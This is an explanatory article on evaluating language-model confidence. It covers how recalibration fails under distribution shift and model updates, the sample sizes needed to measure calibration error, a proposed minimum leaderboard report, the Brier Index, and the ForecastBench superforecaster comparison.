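The classifier had the worst ECE in this table, and its Brier score was no better than the constant's. Platt scaling lowered its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, the best of all. Stated confidence had a low ECE before rescaling but almost no resolution, so rescaling left its Brier score at 0.15. No cut-off on stated confidence would let any answer skip review at the 95% target.

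The last column also shows a limit of AUROC, which averages over all cut-offs. Laya's AUROC is only 0.06 below that of token probability, but Laya could pass almost no answers at a 95% target because too many wrong answers were among those it scored highest. At a 90% target, it could pass 57% of the answers. A user with a fixed target therefore needs to know the share of answers that can be passed at that target, as well as the AUROC.

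The comparison favours the classifier because Alves and Vermeersch trained it on tens of thousands of graded answers, mostly from the same dataset, while the other scores in the table had no such training. The results also come from one small model, and a larger one might judge its own answers better.

### When the repair fails

A recalibration curve fitted on one set of answers can be wrong for new inputs. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) converted Laya's input text to capital letters, which lowered its accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. The curve fitted on ordinary text reduced the ECE to 0.169, while a curve fitted on the capitalized text would have reduced it to 0.116. The old curve achieved 63% of the possible improvement. For Maya-v1, a fine-tuned model, the figure was only 38%.

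New subject matter can also reduce discrimination, which no calibration curve can restore. When Alves and Vermeersch tried six unfamiliar datasets, the share of answers that could skip review at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even with a new cut-off chosen on the new answers. Part of the fall occurred because the model got only 65% of these questions right. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a recalibrated selector let a model answer more TriviaQA questions with a lower error rate. On a second dataset, NQ, better confidence scores were not shown to be better than declining every question.

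Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the subject. Kim and Kang found that a curve fitted to token probabilities after one prompt didn't carry over to another, which is unsurprising because average confidence differed greatly between the two.

Model updates are harder to notice. In the earlier example, where an update corrected 30 of the older model's errors, the share of correct answers among those still at confidence 0.3 rose from 30% to 75%, but a curve fitted before the update would still assign them 0.3.

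*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tests confidence methods on saved copies of open models from different points in pretraining. It uses questions that one copy got right and another got wrong, since these show whether confidence follows the change in knowledge. For Marin 8B on Jeopardy questions, the probability that the model gave to its top answer had an AUROC of 0.886 over all questions, almost the same as the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the copies being tested. On the questions where knowledge had changed, the gap was much larger, 0.760 against 0.825. A check on all questions after an update can therefore miss a problem with the questions that the update affected.

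The repair also requires enough errors to fit a curve, and a model with 99% accuracy makes only about two on 200 held-out questions. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives the smallest differences a test can detect. With 1,000 questions and a 5% error rate, its formulas give about 1.4 points for accuracy and 3.7 points for calibration error (with the paper's constant set to 1). A test can therefore be large enough to compare two models' accuracy but too small to compare their calibration. Of the five benchmarks the paper examined, only MMLU, with 14,042 questions, was large enough to compare calibration reliably.

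### A minimum report

Any single metric can mislead, but a few together would expose every trick described above. A leaderboard should publish at least the following for each model.

- *Accuracy with every question answered.* The prompt states that only right answers count, so a cautious model doesn't lose its place by declining.
- *Right, wrong and declined answers at several stated penalties*, such as 1, 3 and 9. Separate counts show whether a model earned its score with good answers or by declining nearly everything.
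- *The Brier score before and after recalibration.* The difference is the calibration term.
- *A measure of discrimination*, either AUROC or resolution divided by the uncertainty term.
- *Intervals* for all of these and for the paired differences between models, with the number of wrong answers.

The calibration term should be calculated as the difference between the two Brier scores, because binned terms may not sum to the total score. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the sum of the binned terms for stated confidence was off by 0.003 to 0.006, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

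The report also needs the full prompt, the source of the confidence and the rule for marking answers right. The marking rule can matter a great deal. When Kim and Kang switched to accepting only exact matches, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability changed by 0.181 on average if they measured token probability after the bare question. The wording of the request for confidence matters too. In the October study, models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and also chose from five labels such as "certain" and "no idea". The two ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.13. Most of the numerical ratings were 90 or above, but in about a quarter of those cases the same model declined to answer the question when a wrong answer would lose two points.

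Reporting these metrics takes a moderate amount of extra work. One run in which the model answers every question can supply accuracy, confidence and everything calculated from them, and each stated penalty requires another run. Publishing the confidence and outcome of every answer would let outsiders calculate any other metric, and a benchmark with private questions could do this without revealing the questions.

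### One number or a profile

Most readers will look at one column, so a leaderboard has a good reason to offer a headline number. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and human experts on forecasts of real events. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argue that few people know what a Brier score of 0.086 means, because its units are squared probabilities. They propose the Brier Index:

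Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight scores 100%, and always stating 50% scores 50%. The superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.086, which becomes 70.6%. Someone who stated 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that didn't would get the same result. The ranking is the same as with the Brier score.

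In the running example, the older model has an index of 61.3%, the third model 54.2% and the newer one 49.4%. Readers can easily see that the newer model falls below 50%, the index it would get by giving every answer 50% confidence. Few readers would see this from its Brier score of 0.2565.

Kučinskas and colleagues also write that the index is strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader's comment below the post questions this and is right for a single question. If an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected index of 58%, while stating 100% gives 70%. With hundreds of questions, the average Brier score varies so little that the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears.

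The larger problem is that the index doesn't show discrimination separately. A forecaster who states 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't has perfect discrimination but an index of 51%. The index also suits ForecastBench better than a test of models' own answers, where a model could score 100% by answering every question with nonsense and stating a confidence of 0.

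Even in forecasting, people disagree about what the headline result shows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty. It also notes that on another ForecastBench leaderboard, superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but a single number does hide both the adjustment and the gap on market questions.

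For models that answer questions, a better headline score is the average over a published range of penalties, because it rewards both right answers and useful confidence. On the earlier average over penalties from 1 to 9, the older model scores 80.0 points, the third model 75.0 and the newer one 70.9. After recalibration, the newer model would score 76.3 and overtake the third. Between those two, the third is therefore the better choice for someone who has to use the models as they are, and the newer one is better for someone who can recalibrate them. Readers need the calibration and discrimination columns as well as the headline score to make that choice.
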